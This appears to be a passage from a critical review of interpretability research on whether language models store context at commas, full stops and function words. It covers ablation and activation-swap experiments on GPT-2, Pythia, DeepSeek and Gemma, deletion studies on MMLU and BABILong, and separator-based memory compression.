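For the third row, they replaced each comma's entire state with the average state of all commas in the dataset. This did about as much damage as removing the single direction, so the sentiment value seems to be almost everything that an individual comma contributes to this task beyond what any comma would. The result also makes it unlikely that the damage comes from giving the later layers strange inputs, since the average state is not far from a real comma's state.

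These tests show that the model reads sentiment from commas, but not that it stores more there than elsewhere. Removing the direction from an equal number of articles or nouns would allow that comparison. Tigges and colleagues found similar collection points at content words. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit of nine attention heads processed the artificial reviews, and two of them wrote sentiment to the second "movie", a noun just before the answer, even though the text also had a comma and a full stop. In Pythia-2.8B, a repeated name and the verb "feels" played a similar role. These tokens have little in common grammatically, but they all come after the emotional words and before the answer.

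### Commas in a story about two people

Pythia-2.8B was also tested on stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. After an invitation to a gala, the story ends with "John feels very", and the model has to choose between "excited" and "nervous". To choose correctly, it has to connect each attitude with the right person.

Tigges and colleagues exchanged value vectors, which determine what attention heads copy from a position, between versions of a story with opposite attitudes, and held the attention weights fixed. Exchanging the values for whole phrases such as "John hates parties," lowered the logit difference by 75 percent. Exchanging only the commas lowered it by 37 percent, about as much as exchanging only the words before them, which lowered it by 38 percent.

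With the weights fixed, as in the Peru example, the 37 percent measures how much the model normally draws from the commas, not how much it would lose if it adapted to working without them.

Another version of the experiment replaced the commas with full stops and added irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycles after each attitude. With no irrelevant text, swapping the activations at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping those at the phrases before them. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on summaries stored at punctuation when contexts are longer. However, the ratio can also rise because the effect of the phrases falls while that of the full stops stays the same. The longest irrelevant text was also short compared with the thousands of tokens a model can read.

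### Logic puzzles with only the punctuation left

Sentiment is a single value, so it takes up little room in a comma's state, but a fact about a named person needs more. Chauhan and Geiger reported in a 2024 workshop paper, *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, that a GPT-2 trained on logic puzzles gathers crucial information about facts and rules at full stops. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) extended the work to DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma-2 2B, and added experiments in which they erased punctuation states or kept only those states.

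The puzzles come from the RuleTaker dataset. A short one reads "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", and the possible answers are True, False and Unknown. None of the three models could solve these puzzles reliably, so Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on puzzles of this kind. Afterwards GPT-2 and Gemma answered 96 percent of new puzzles correctly and DeepSeek 93 percent.

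They then chose one layer at a time, set some of the states after that layer to zero, and ran the remaining layers. To test necessity, they erased the states at the full stops and the question mark, and to test sufficiency, they erased all the others. They number GPT-2's twelve layers from 0, so the last is layer 11.

In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, accuracy stayed high when only the states at punctuation marks were kept, and was very low when only those states were removed. By this standard, the full stops and question mark together are both necessary and sufficient in five of the model's twelve layers. In DeepSeek, which has 24 layers, they are sufficient in the first and last but necessary only in the first. In Gemma, they are sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but no layer meets both conditions.

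### The question mark and the answer position

Separate tests of the two punctuation marks in GPT-2 suggest that the result in the five layers depends more on the question mark than on the full stops. The question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in layer 4 and in layers 7 to 11. The full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4, and they were sufficient in layer 7.

Each prompt ends with the question, so the model computes its answer at the question mark or right next to it. If it answers from the question mark, the result for layer 11 is inevitable, as it would be for any other last token, such as the colon of "Answer:". The result for layers 7 to 10 doesn't follow as directly, because later layers could still move information from other positions. It suggests that by layer 7, GPT-2 has moved most of the information needed for the answer to the end of the prompt,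 but this may have nothing to do with punctuation.

The full stops in layer 7 come before the question, so their states cannot contain anything about what it asks. If an experimenter erases every other state, including those of the question's own words, the model cannot distinguish "Is Harry round?" from "Is Harry tall?". Yet Chauhan and colleagues report high accuracy in this condition, and suggest that information moves from the full stops to the question mark in layer 7. With prompts in the format they describe, accuracy could be high only if the facts and rules alone were usually enough to predict the answer, or if one answer was much more common than the others.

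An uneven mix of answers would also help explain the result at DeepSeek's last layer. If the model reads its answer from one of the punctuation marks, erasing them there should ruin its accuracy. If it reads the answer from another token, keeping only punctuation should make it give the same answer to every puzzle. Punctuation can therefore be sufficient but not necessary after the last layer only if a constant answer scores reasonably well in one of the two tests. Before fine-tuning, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and Gemma 45, and with solved examples in the prompt both scored 44. Models that nearly always gave the most common of three answers could get these scores.

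Chauhan and colleagues set no accuracy threshold for calling a position necessary or sufficient. Running the model with every state set to zero would give its score without any information about the puzzle, which could serve as a baseline for a threshold.

### What a model does with zeros

Attention heads still give some weight to erased positions. GPT-2 rescales each state before using it, which turns a vector of zeros into the same fixed vector at every erased position. When only the punctuation is kept in a prompt of a hundred tokens, the heads may mix five real states with 95 identical copies of a vector that never occurs in normal text.

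One GPT-2 result shows how misleading this can be. In layer 4, the question mark was enough when all other states were zero. But when Chauhan and colleagues erased only the full stops, accuracy was low, although the question mark and every word were still there. They suggest that the other tokens dilute the question mark. To test this, they kept the question mark, erased the full stops and restored one in fifteen, one in five, half or four fifths of the remaining tokens. Accuracy fell as they restored more tokens.

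All of these tokens are present in the undamaged model, which solves 96 percent of the puzzles. The restored states therefore do harm only in combination with the erased full stops. Sufficiency here depends on more than which states hold the necessary information, because restoring more of the original information can make the answer worse. The question mark was also sufficient in layers 4 and 7 but not in layers 5 and 6. If it held a steadily growing summary, it would have stayed sufficient after layer 4, so the effect of the zeros probably differs between layers.

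Erasing a full stop's state in layer 0 mostly removes the information that the token is a full stop, because the state has been through only one round of attention. The model may then fail to separate one fact from the next, as it might if the full stops were deleted from the text. This loss of structure could explain why full stops are necessary in the earliest layers.

Zeroing can also make a position look less important than it is. Chauhan and colleagues point out that other parts of a network sometimes compensate for an erased component, which is partly why they tested sufficiency. More generally, *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) warns that an effective intervention at one location doesn't prove that the information is localised there, because interventions elsewhere may work equally well. Chauhan and colleagues tested necessity and sufficiency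 only for punctuation, and leave other kinds of token to future work.

### Moving "Ben is purple" into a text about Dave

An interchange intervention avoids the zeros, since the replacement state comes from a real text. Chauhan and colleagues used it to find out whether the first full stop carries the sentence before it. One of their examples works as follows:

1. The model reads "Ben is purple. Adam is cool. All happy are sad." The experimenter saves the state at the first full stop after a chosen layer, say layer 4.
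2. The model reads "Dave is nice. Fiona is grey. If someone is happy, they are cool.", followed by the question "Is Ben purple?". This text has no information about Ben, so the right answer is Unknown.
3. The experimenter repeats the second run and, after layer 4, replaces the state at the full stop behind "Dave is nice" with the saved one. The later layers continue from there.
4. If the model now answers True, it must have learned from the full stop that Ben is purple. Every other state comes from a text that doesn't mention him, apart from the question.

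After such a swap in layer 4, GPT-2's answer matched the one that the other text would give more often than after a swap in any other layer. In DeepSeek, the share of matching answers was just above 20 percent in the first layers, jumped to around 60 percent in layer 4 and fell back to 20 percent. In Gemma, the swap had a negligible effect in every layer.

The timing of the peak is informative because a swap can come too early or too late. After layer 3, the full stop may not yet hold a summary of the sentence, and layer 4 would then add "Dave is nice" to the swapped-in state. After layer 5, later positions may already have read the original state. In DeepSeek, where the peak is a single layer wide, the full stop most plausibly receives the summary in layer 4, and later positions read it in layer 5. The full stop may well keep the summary until the end of the network, but the experiment would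 not detect this, because a swap only has an effect while later positions still have to read the summary.

Swapping the words in the first sentence but not its full stop gave results that fit this account. The swaps worked well in the earliest layers of all three models, then quickly lost their effect. In GPT-2 the decline ended in the layer where the full stop's effect peaked, and in DeepSeek much of it happened in layer 4. Chauhan and colleagues tentatively conclude that information from the sentence moves into the full stop over the first four layers. They found a similar pattern for the second sentence and its full stop. They find it puzzling that erasing the full stops already lowered accuracy in layer 0, instead of doing more damage layer by layer as information arrived.

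The measure's absolute values are hard to interpret because it combines two kinds of question. Some, like the one about Ben, test whether the new information has arrived, and others test whether the old information has gone. In one of the paper's examples, the answer should change from True to Unknown. Any serious damage to the state could cause that change, so it would count as a successful swap even if no information had moved between the texts. Results for the two kinds would have to be reported separately to show how much of the 60 percent is real transfer.

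The last layer provides a baseline for this measure. Swapping a state after the last layer can affect only the prediction at that state's own position, because no attention follows. If the model gives its answer at the end of the prompt, any agreement that remains must be coincidental. For the first full stop in DeepSeek, the baseline is about 20 percent, and agreement in layer 4 is some 40 points higher, which is still a large effect.

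The same baseline casts doubt on another result in the paper. In rules of the form "All blue things are nice", Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the state at "nice" with the state at "great" from another rule. Agreement never fell below about 40 percent in any layer, and in DeepSeek and Gemma it was constant. They infer that the models return to the predicate in every layer. But if agreement is as high after the last layer as it is before, the swap may have had no effect. Agreement does change for rules with "if" and "then". In GPT-2 it fell from around 50 percent in the first layer to 5 percent in layer 6, so by then the model no longer depended on the state at the swapped word.

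### Fine-tuning and differences between the models

Punctuation seems to matter most in GPT-2, less in DeepSeek and least in Gemma. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that this may depend on how much text each model can process, its architecture, or how it learned. The three models differ in all these respects, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

| | GPT-2 Small | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Gemma-2 2B |
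|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 1.3 billion | 2 billion |
| Context length (tokens) | 1,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| Fine-tuning | All weights | LoRA | LoRA |
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 27% | 44% | 45% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Layers where punctuation is necessary and sufficient | 5 of 12 | 1 of 24 | None |
| Swap at the first full stop | Peak in layer 4 | Peak in layer 4 | Negligible effect |

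The paper's text ranks Gemma as the model with the longest context, ahead of DeepSeek, but its table lists a longer context for DeepSeek. Using the table's figures, the role of punctuation does not decline steadily as context length increases. It does decline as the number of parameters increases, although three data points are weak evidence for a trend.

The type of fine-tuning follows the same order. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Chauhan and colleagues used it for DeepSeek and Gemma but retrained every weight of GPT-2, which needed to improve the most. RuleTaker texts consist of short statements, each ending in a full stop, so collecting each statement's information at its full stop would make the puzzles easier to solve. GPT-2 may have learned to do this during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning GPT-2 with LoRA and Gemma in full would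 be a simple test of this.

The architecture table doesn't help settle the matter, because it misclassifies GPT-2. It lists GPT-2 as a "Post-LN" model, which normalises (rescales) its states after each attention or feed-forward step, and the other two as "Pre-LN", which normalise them before. GPT-2 is also Pre-LN, since OpenAI moved the normalisation to the start of each step when it designed the model. The preprint, *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), has the same entry, so the error didn't arise in the final typesetting. The error matters because the published paper lists normalisation among the possible reasons for Gemma's and DeepSeek's weaker response to punctuation, and GPT-2 doesn't differ from them in whether it is Pre-LN or Post-LN.

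There is also some doubt about which models the results describe. Gemma-2 2B has 26 layers, but the plots for Gemma end at about layer 17, and the older Gemma 2B has 18 layers. Either the experiments left out the last eight layers of the newer model or they used the older one. This matters because Chauhan and colleagues offer distillation, in which a model learns from a larger model's predictions, as one reason for Gemma's results, and Google did not train the older model that way. Their appendix also describes GPT-2 Small as a version fine-tuned to write patent claims but links to OpenAI's original, which is probably a citation mistake.

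Model size alone is an unlikely explanation, because Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia-2.8B, which is larger than all three of these models and had no fine-tuning, still depended on commas. Their expectation about longer contexts is the opposite of Chauhan and colleagues' proposal that models with short context windows rely more on punctuation. They could both be right, because the first concerns the distance between two places in a text and the second concerns the longest text a model can take. The tasks also differ, since a comma that holds one sentiment value does much less than a full stop that holds "Ben is purple" in a form the model can use to draw conclusions.

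### Models that keep mainly separators in memory

If the states at punctuation marks were sufficient, a model could save a good deal of memory by keeping only those. While generating text, a language model stores the key and value vectors of all earlier positions to avoid recomputing them, and this store grows with every token. Wang and colleagues' compression test with label states reduced the store for few-shot prompts, and other researchers have tried to do the same for text in general.

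*Anchor-based Large Language Models* (2024) describes models that divide a text into sequences and assign an anchor token to each. A token can attend to earlier tokens in its own sequence, but only to the anchors of previous sequences. Suppose the sequences are ten sentences of 20 tokens each, including the anchor. In an ordinary model, the last token can attend to all 200 positions, including its own. With this restriction, it can attend to only 29, which are the 20 in its own sentence and the nine earlier anchors.

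The restriction applies during training to force the model to compress each sequence into the anchor. Because the anchors are the only link to earlier sentences, a model that stored nothing in them would make worse predictions, and training would correct this wherever the anchor was, even at a meaningless symbol added to the vocabulary. A good result therefore shows that a transformer can learn to summarise a sentence at one position, but it provides little evidence about whether an ordinary model, which can always attend to the earlier words directly, does so at full stops.

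*SepLLM* (2024) aims to compress each segment of text into the punctuation mark or other separator that follows it. The method also keeps the first few tokens of the text, which receive a lot of attention whatever they are, and a window of the most recent tokens. The paper adapts the method to models of different designs and sizes, including Pythia-12B, Llama-3-8B and Falcon-40B. It also tests the method on the needle-in-a-haystack task, in which a model must retrieve a piece of information hidden in a long text. *SepLLM* reports success in most cases, whereas StreamingLLM, an earlier method, could not do the task.

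StreamingLLM is a useful comparison because it also keeps the first tokens and a recent window, but no separators in between. A window alone can carry information over long distances, since each layer can pass it to slightly later positions. With a window of 200 tokens and 32 layers, information could in principle travel 6,400 tokens. This is also possible in StreamingLLM, so its failure suggests that the separators make the needle retrievable.

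If the model was trained with the reduced memory, this result is open to the same objection as the anchor models, because training may have put the information at the separators. The result would be much better evidence that ordinary models leave usable details there if the weights were unchanged. It would still need a control in which the model keeps the same number of other tokens, spaced just as evenly through the text. Keeping a separator after every clause samples the whole text at short intervals, and keeping a noun or an article at similar intervals might work nearly as well.

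## Deleting, replacing and inserting function words and punctuation in the text

Editing the text is the easiest way to test whether a model needs its function tokens, because it requires no access to hidden states. Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted stopwords, punctuation and articles from two benchmarks, and accuracy fell in 39 of 40 comparisons. They see this as consistent with their decoding results and conclude that models often store key contextual signals in such tokens. But deletion also changes a text's meaning, grammar and familiarity, and these changes could cause the same losses even if the deleted tokens stored no context.

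### Five deletion rules on two benchmarks

MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The models answered them without solved examples in the prompt. BABILong-4k scatters simple facts through up to 4,000 tokens of text from books, and the model has to find the relevant ones to answer a question.

Four of the rules delete all tokens of one kind: stopwords, punctuation, both, or only "a", "an" and "the". For the fifth, Razzhigaev and colleagues asked GPT-4o to delete stopwords and punctuation only where this would not change the meaning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

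| Benchmark and model | Full text | No stopwords | No punctuation | Neither | No articles | GPT-4o's selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 34.7 | 39.1 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 37.7 |
| MMLU, Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 35.9 | 41.1 | 35.0 | 41.3 | 39.2 |
| MMLU, Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 36.5 | 41.9 | 35.1 | 41.5 | 40.3 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 33.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 34.6 |
| BABILong, Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 | 33.4 | 37.7 | 32.2 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
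| BABILong, Mistral-7B | 37.3 | 32.4 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 36.8 | 31.2 |
| BABILong, Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 33.1 | 35.9 | 30.7 | 38.9 | 36.0 |
| BABILong, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6 | 32.6 | 33.3 | 32.2 | 34.8 | 30.8 |

Guessing scores 25 percent on MMLU, so Llama-3-8B is only 18.0 points above chance with the full text. Measured against this margin, the losses look larger:

| Model on MMLU | Points above chance | No stopwords | No punctuation | Neither | No articles | GPT-4o's selection |
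|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.8 | −34% | −5% | −38% | −8% | −14% |
| Mistral-7B | 17.3 | −37% | −7% | −42% | −6% | −18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.0 | −36% | −6% | −44% | −8% | −15% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.2 | −27% | −13% | −36% | −5% | −14% |

Deleting stopwords clearly hurts performance, but deleting either punctuation or articles lowers the MMLU score by only about one point. If deletion did harm by destroying stored context, one would expect a larger drop, because determiners and punctuation had the best scores in the decoding results. The comparison with stopwords is rough, because stopwords include the articles and many other words, and the paper doesn't report how many tokens each rule deleted.

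Razzhigaev and colleagues say the losses are especially pronounced on BABILong and connect this with its long texts. That holds for punctuation, where deletion lowers scores by an average of 3.9 points on BABILong and 1.1 on MMLU. For stopwords, the average losses are closer, at 5.8 and 5.3 points, and Mistral and Llama-3-8B lose less on BABILong than on MMLU. Deleting the articles barely changes Llama-3-8B's BABILong score (from 38.8 to 38.9 percent), but lowers Mistral's by half a point and Llama-3.2-3B's by 3.4 points. The paper doesn't give error margins or the number of BABILong questions. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of one such score would be about 1.5 points, so some of these differences could be noise.

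BABILong questions have no list of options, so there is no obvious chance level to subtract. But the four models start between 36.6 and 42.0 percent and all fall to between 30.7 and 32.2 percent without stopwords or punctuation. A model may be able to score about 31 percent by naming a plausible place or person from the text. If so, the points lost understate the damage on BABILong, as they do on MMLU.

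### Losses that need no context store

Some stopwords change what a sentence means. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) gives an example with two sentences about Cinderella. In one, she looked for a slipper hidden in the castle, and in the other, she looked at one hidden by the castle. Without stopwords, both become "Cinderella looked slipper hidden castle", and a model can't tell them apart because the information that distinguished them was in the deleted words themselves.

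Deleting stopwords removes more or less meaning depending on the list. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026) counts 198 words in the English list of the NLTK toolkit, 318 in scikit-learn's and 326 in spaCy's. All three lists include "not". With NLTK's list, "Which of the following is not a noble gas?" becomes "following noble gas?", and a model that picks a noble gas gets the question wrong. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't print their list and name only "the", "an" and "and" as examples, so it is unclear whether they deleted negations.

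BABILong would be affected in a similar way. Its facts come from an older collection, bAbI, in which a typical question is "Where is Mary?". NLTK's list contains both "where" and "is", so deleting the listed words leaves only "Mary?". The paper doesn't specify whether the rules applied to the questions as well as the surrounding text. If they did, some of the losses came from questions whose meaning was no longer clear.

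Punctuation separates sentences. In BABILong, a fact such as "Mary went to the kitchen." appears in the middle of a passage from a book, and without full stops it merges with the text around it. The model may then fail to recognise it as a separate statement. This would explain why deleting punctuation hurts performance more on BABILong than on MMLU, even if full stops don't store summaries. Tigges and colleagues' suggestion that models rely more on stored summaries in longer contexts would also explain it, and deletion alone can't show which explanation is right.

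Removing stopwords can slightly lower accuracy even in simple classifiers that have no hidden states and so cannot store context at a stopword or comma. *Stop Removing Stopwords* tested classifiers that categorize legal opinions using the words and short phrases in them. Accuracy was lower after stopword removal in all twelve tests, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The tests reused the same documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from twelve independent tests.

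Models also react to unfamiliar formatting. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) changed the one character that separates the examples in a prompt. For one model and benchmark, accuracy ranged from 77.6 to 82.6 percent across 30 characters. For another pairing, it ranged from 35.0 percent with a question mark to 74.9 percent with an exclamation mark. Both marks occupy a position and could hold context, yet accuracy differed by 40 points. The largest loss in the deletion experiments is 9.8 points, which unfamiliar text alone could explain.

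Razzhigaev and colleagues did not delete an equal number of nouns and verbs, or of randomly chosen tokens, which would have helped show how large the losses are in comparison. Deleting that many nouns would probably do far more damage, but few people would take this as proof that nouns store the context of the preceding text.

### GPT-4o as an editor

Razzhigaev and colleagues stress that performance drops even when a strong model, GPT-4o, deletes only what it classifies as irrelevant. This selection is supposed to rule out changes of meaning. On MMLU, it lowers scores by 1.6 to 3.1 points. For three of the four models, that is less than half the drop from deleting all stopwords. Much of the loss from full stopword removal therefore comes from deleting words that GPT-4o kept, presumably because they mattered to the meaning.

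The instruction is less strict than this description suggests. When removing everything would change the meaning, GPT-4o was told to delete only the words "that contribute the least to the meaning while preserving readability". This allows small changes in meaning. The paper reports no check of the edited texts.

It also matters whether GPT-4o deleted only what it was supposed to. In a comparable task in *PersianPunc* (2026), GPT-4o had to add punctuation to Persian text without changing anything else, but in about 5 percent of the samples it removed words, replaced informal ones or corrected supposed errors. *Investigating Large Language Models' Linguistic Abilities for Text Preprocessing* (2025) found that language models often delete other words too when asked to remove stopwords. For BABILong, GPT-4o had to copy texts of up to 4,000 tokens, and leaving out a single fact could make a question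 unanswerable.

On BABILong, Mistral and Qwen score slightly lower when GPT-4o chooses which stopwords and punctuation to remove than when all of them are removed. Mistral scores 31.2 and 31.4 percent, respectively, and Qwen scores 30.8 and 32.2. These differences mean little if both models are already close to guessing, but it would be strange for edits that preserve the meaning to lower their scores that far. If all four models read the same edited texts, missing facts can't fully explain the drop, because the two Llama models lost only about three points.

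### Content words as a comparison

An older experiment did control for the number of deleted words. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, a network that has no attention to earlier positions and carries a running state from each word to the next. They gave it 300 tokens of newspaper text and deleted either the content words or the function words that were more than a certain distance before the word it had to predict. For comparison, they deleted the same number of tokens at random.

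When the deletions started five tokens back, removing the content words raised perplexity by about 65 percent, while random deletion raised it by 17 percent. Removing the function words raised it by about 15 percent, about as much as removing random words. When the deletions started 20 tokens back, only removing the content words still made a noticeable difference. Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that function words help keep the current sentence grammatical and that the network retains only the rough topic of distant text.

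They call their losses upper bounds, because they had trained the network on normal text and a network trained on shortened text would cope better. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, removed this problem by training a new model for each kind of deletion. The models had the GPT-2 design and learned from about 103 million words of Wikipedia. Each received 512 tokens of shortened text followed by normal text, and had to predict the normal part. The share of useful information that a deletion destroys is

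$$A = \frac{L_{\text{short}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

where $L$ is the loss on the normal part when the model gets the earlier text in shortened form, in full or not at all. With losses of 3.013, 3.000 and 3.100 nats, for example, $A$ would be 13 percent.

Keeping only the nouns and verbs destroyed 13 percent of the usable information, measured over the first 256 tokens of normal text, and keeping only the nouns destroyed 20 percent. Keeping only the function words, which in their examples include commas and full stops, destroyed considerably more. Over the next 256 tokens, a model that saw only the content words of the earlier text predicted better than one that saw all of it. Deleting words can't add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shorter text made it harder for the model to memorise details of its training data.

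They also tested the same deletions on a model trained on normal text. Here the deletions did a lot of damage, even those that had destroyed hardly any useful information before. Most of the harm in this setting came from giving the model a kind of text it hadn't been trained on. The models in Razzhigaev and colleagues' experiments hadn't been trained on text without stopwords either.

These percentages are shares of a small improvement, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowers perplexity by only about 4 percent, or 0.04 nats per token. The models also always had some normal text directly before the word they were predicting. O'Connor and Andreas warn that the results could be very different for question answering.

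These results are consistent with the claim that function tokens hold a lot of context, because a word can add little to a text while the state at its position holds a lot that a decoder can recover. A model could do without the comma in "In Peru, the capital is", but if the comma is there, the model can use its position to store information about the preceding text. A model trained only on text without function words, such as "Peru capital", has to store the same information at "capital", and it learns to do so in training.

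After retraining, the shortened text is no longer unfamiliar to the model, and the model no longer depends on any positions where it used to store context. The experiment shows that English function words add little information about distant text, but a model trained on normal text may still store context at their positions.

### Shortened prompts in newer models

Companies usually charge for language models by the token, so deleting words that seem dispensable can save money. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that does this, mainly using NLTK's stopword list. The program keeps the names of people, places and organisations. The paper justifies the deletions by calling function words "frequent and individually low-information".

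Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, tested eight models on five benchmarks to see whether this saves money. At the mildest level, they deleted determiners, prepositions, conjunctions, particles, "to" and modal verbs such as "can" from the question. This level keeps punctuation and "not", so a reversed meaning is less of a problem than with the usual stopword lists. Accuracy fell all the same, and most of the models they paid for by the token gave longer answers:

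| Model | Change in cost | Change in output tokens | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.6% | +0.1 | −15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +15.4% | +18.0 | −15.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +3.1% | +9.9 | −15.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +5.1% | +12.9 | −15.7 |

Providers charge several times more for output than for input, so a few extra words in the answer can cancel the saving. At stricter levels, which keep only nouns, numbers and at first verbs, accuracy fell to single digits in the worst cases. Deleting function words can therefore still affect newer and larger models. But the answers may be longer only because the models have to work out what the question was, and Adeyemi and colleagues did not compare the mildest level with deleting an equal number of content words.

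In *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly deleted half the words and averaged the results of GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Claude-3-Haiku. Accuracy on school-level maths problems fell from 33.7 to 3.0 percent, as expected when half the numbers may be missing. Scores on questions about long documents barely changed. On a scale up to 1, they fell from 0.149 to 0.146 for single documents and rose from 0.095 to 0.108 for several documents.

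The models already did so badly on the long documents that deleting words could hardly make them do worse. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that deleting function words is especially harmful in long texts, since deleting a random half of the words removes about half of the function words. Zhang, Li and colleagues also deleted individual words. Deleting "a" did some harm, while deleting "the" had almost no effect, and effects were larger in long contexts. The BABILong experiment deleted all articles together, which would hide such a difference.

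### Replacing tokens in their positions

Deleting a function word also moves all later words forward, so *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) compared deletion with masking, which replaces each function word with a neutral symbol. Deletion reduced the models' ability to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more than masking did. The paper attributes the difference to positional information. Masking also leaves a position where the model can gather context, so the result would also fit a model that stores context there. But judging a single sentence requires little memory of earlier text.

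Dangal and Shakya used replacement to find out whether function tokens help a model predict a later word. Their idea is a relay chain, in which context passes from one function token to the next over distances too long for direct attention. The test works as follows:

1. They choose a content word in a Wikipedia text and record the probability the model gives it.
2. They replace all prepositions, all articles or all punctuation marks within a certain distance before that word with newlines.
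3. As a control, they replace the same number of randomly chosen content tokens instead.
4. They repeat this for about twenty distances between 5 and 105 tokens and count how often the function tokens do more damage than the control.

The table gives the average change in probability, and in brackets the number of distances at which function tokens mattered more.

| Replaced tokens | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
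|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | −0.022 (7 of 20) | −0.020 (8 of 21) | −0.054 (2 of 21) |
| Prepositions | −0.028 (7 of 20) | −0.012 (0 of 21) | −0.088 (16 of 21) |
| Punctuation | −0.009 (0 of 20) | −0.009 (1 of 21) | −0.026 (0 of 21) |

Prepositions in OPT-1.3B are the only clear case of function words or punctuation doing more damage than content words. In LLaMA-1B prepositions never do more damage, and punctuation hardly ever does in any model. Dangal and Shakya attribute the difference to how the models represent position. OPT adds a fixed vector for each position in the text, while LLaMA builds relative distance into the calculation of attention and may not need prepositions to mark position. GPT-2 represents position as OPT does but shows no such pattern, which they attribute to its having fewer layers. These two explanations could have accounted for almost any result across only three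 models.

The result for OPT also looks weaker in detail:

| Distance (tokens) | Prepositions replaced | Content tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.064 | −0.126 |
| 20 | −0.078 | −0.073 |
| 25 | −0.078 | −0.081 |
| 50 | −0.094 | −0.063 |
| 60 | −0.095 | −0.068 |
| 95 | −0.092 | −0.098 |

Two thirds of the damage in the 60-token window already appears in the 5-token window. A preposition directly before a noun phrase makes a noun more likely, so losing it would hurt the prediction even if prepositions relayed no context. Because the larger windows contain the smaller ones, losing the nearest prepositions affects the result at every distance, and the 16 successes out of 21 are far from independent.

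The control replaces the right number of tokens, but probably at the wrong distances from the target. Suppose the last 60 tokens contain 6 prepositions and 24 content tokens. The test replaces all 6 prepositions, including the one closest to the target, while the control replaces each content token with a chance of one in four, so it usually leaves the most important content word in place. This may be why the control does twice as much damage in the 5-token window as in the 50-token window. Replacing prepositions could do more damage than the control at long distances because the control becomes weaker, not because the model needs a relay.

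The statistics also have problems. Dangal and Shakya include a distance of 25 tokens among those where the effect is significantly specific to prepositions, although the control did more damage there. They also state that repeating the experiment with identical settings changed the average effects by up to a factor of two. For LLaMA-1B, replacing prepositions at long distances improved the rank of the right word, but none of that model's results remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

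The newlines can distort the results in both directions. A newline in the middle of a phrase suggests a new paragraph and may do harm unrelated to the loss of the preposition. A newline that replaces a comma or full stop still marks a boundary and occupies a position where context can collect. In few-shot experiments, Bai and colleagues found newlines to be among the most important tokens in the prompt. Replacing punctuation with newlines could therefore leave its function largely intact, which makes the near-zero counts for punctuation weak evidence that punctuation is unimportant.

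### Adding commas

In another experiment, Dangal and Shakya inserted commas into the text. The most successful of their four methods puts a comma between any two adjacent content words. They describe these places as approximate clause boundaries, but the rule also turns "the old harbour wall" into "the old, harbour, wall". As a control, they inserted the same number of random content words at random places.

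For GPT-2 at a distance of 80 tokens, inserting commas lowered the probability of the right word by 0.007, and inserting random words lowered it by 0.029. Both insertions made the model do worse than with the original text, although the paper presents the result as a benefit of commas. An extra comma is less disruptive than an extra noun in the wrong place. The commas and random words were also inserted at different positions, so one can't tell how much of the difference is due to the comma.

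The paper is also inconsistent about whether a negative change means more or less damage. According to the table caption for this experiment, negative changes mean less damage than the baseline, but the text describes GPT-2's −0.007 as damage and small positive changes in LLaMA-1B as harm too. If the numbers mean the same as in the replacement experiment, commas slightly hurt GPT-2 and OPT and made little difference to LLaMA-1B.

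LLaMA-3.2-3B seems to be the exception, because commas improved its rankings. At 50 tokens, the right word moved up by an average of 3,294 places, compared with 280 for the control. A word that can climb thousands of places was very unlikely before and may still be unlikely afterwards. Dangal and Shakya report that the probabilities changed by only about 0.00001, and attribute this to the model's large vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. However, LLaMA-3.2-1B has the same vocabulary, and its probabilities changed by up to 0.01. The significance tests for the 3B model used four random samples of text and compared the commas with no change, not with the control.

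Comparing the four methods with each other avoids some of these problems, because all of them insert commas. Inserting a comma every 10 or 20 tokens worked less well than inserting commas between content words, so the position of a comma seems to matter. One would expect this if models use commas to recognise structure, whether or not they also store context in them.

### Increasing attention to function tokens

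If later words depend on context stored at function tokens, giving these tokens more attention might help. Dangal and Shakya tested this by adding a number to the score of every function token before the model turns the scores into attention weights:

$$A'(q,j) = \operatorname{softmax}_j\big(s_{q,j} + B_j\big), \qquad B_j = \begin{cases}\delta & \text{if } j \text{ is a function token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

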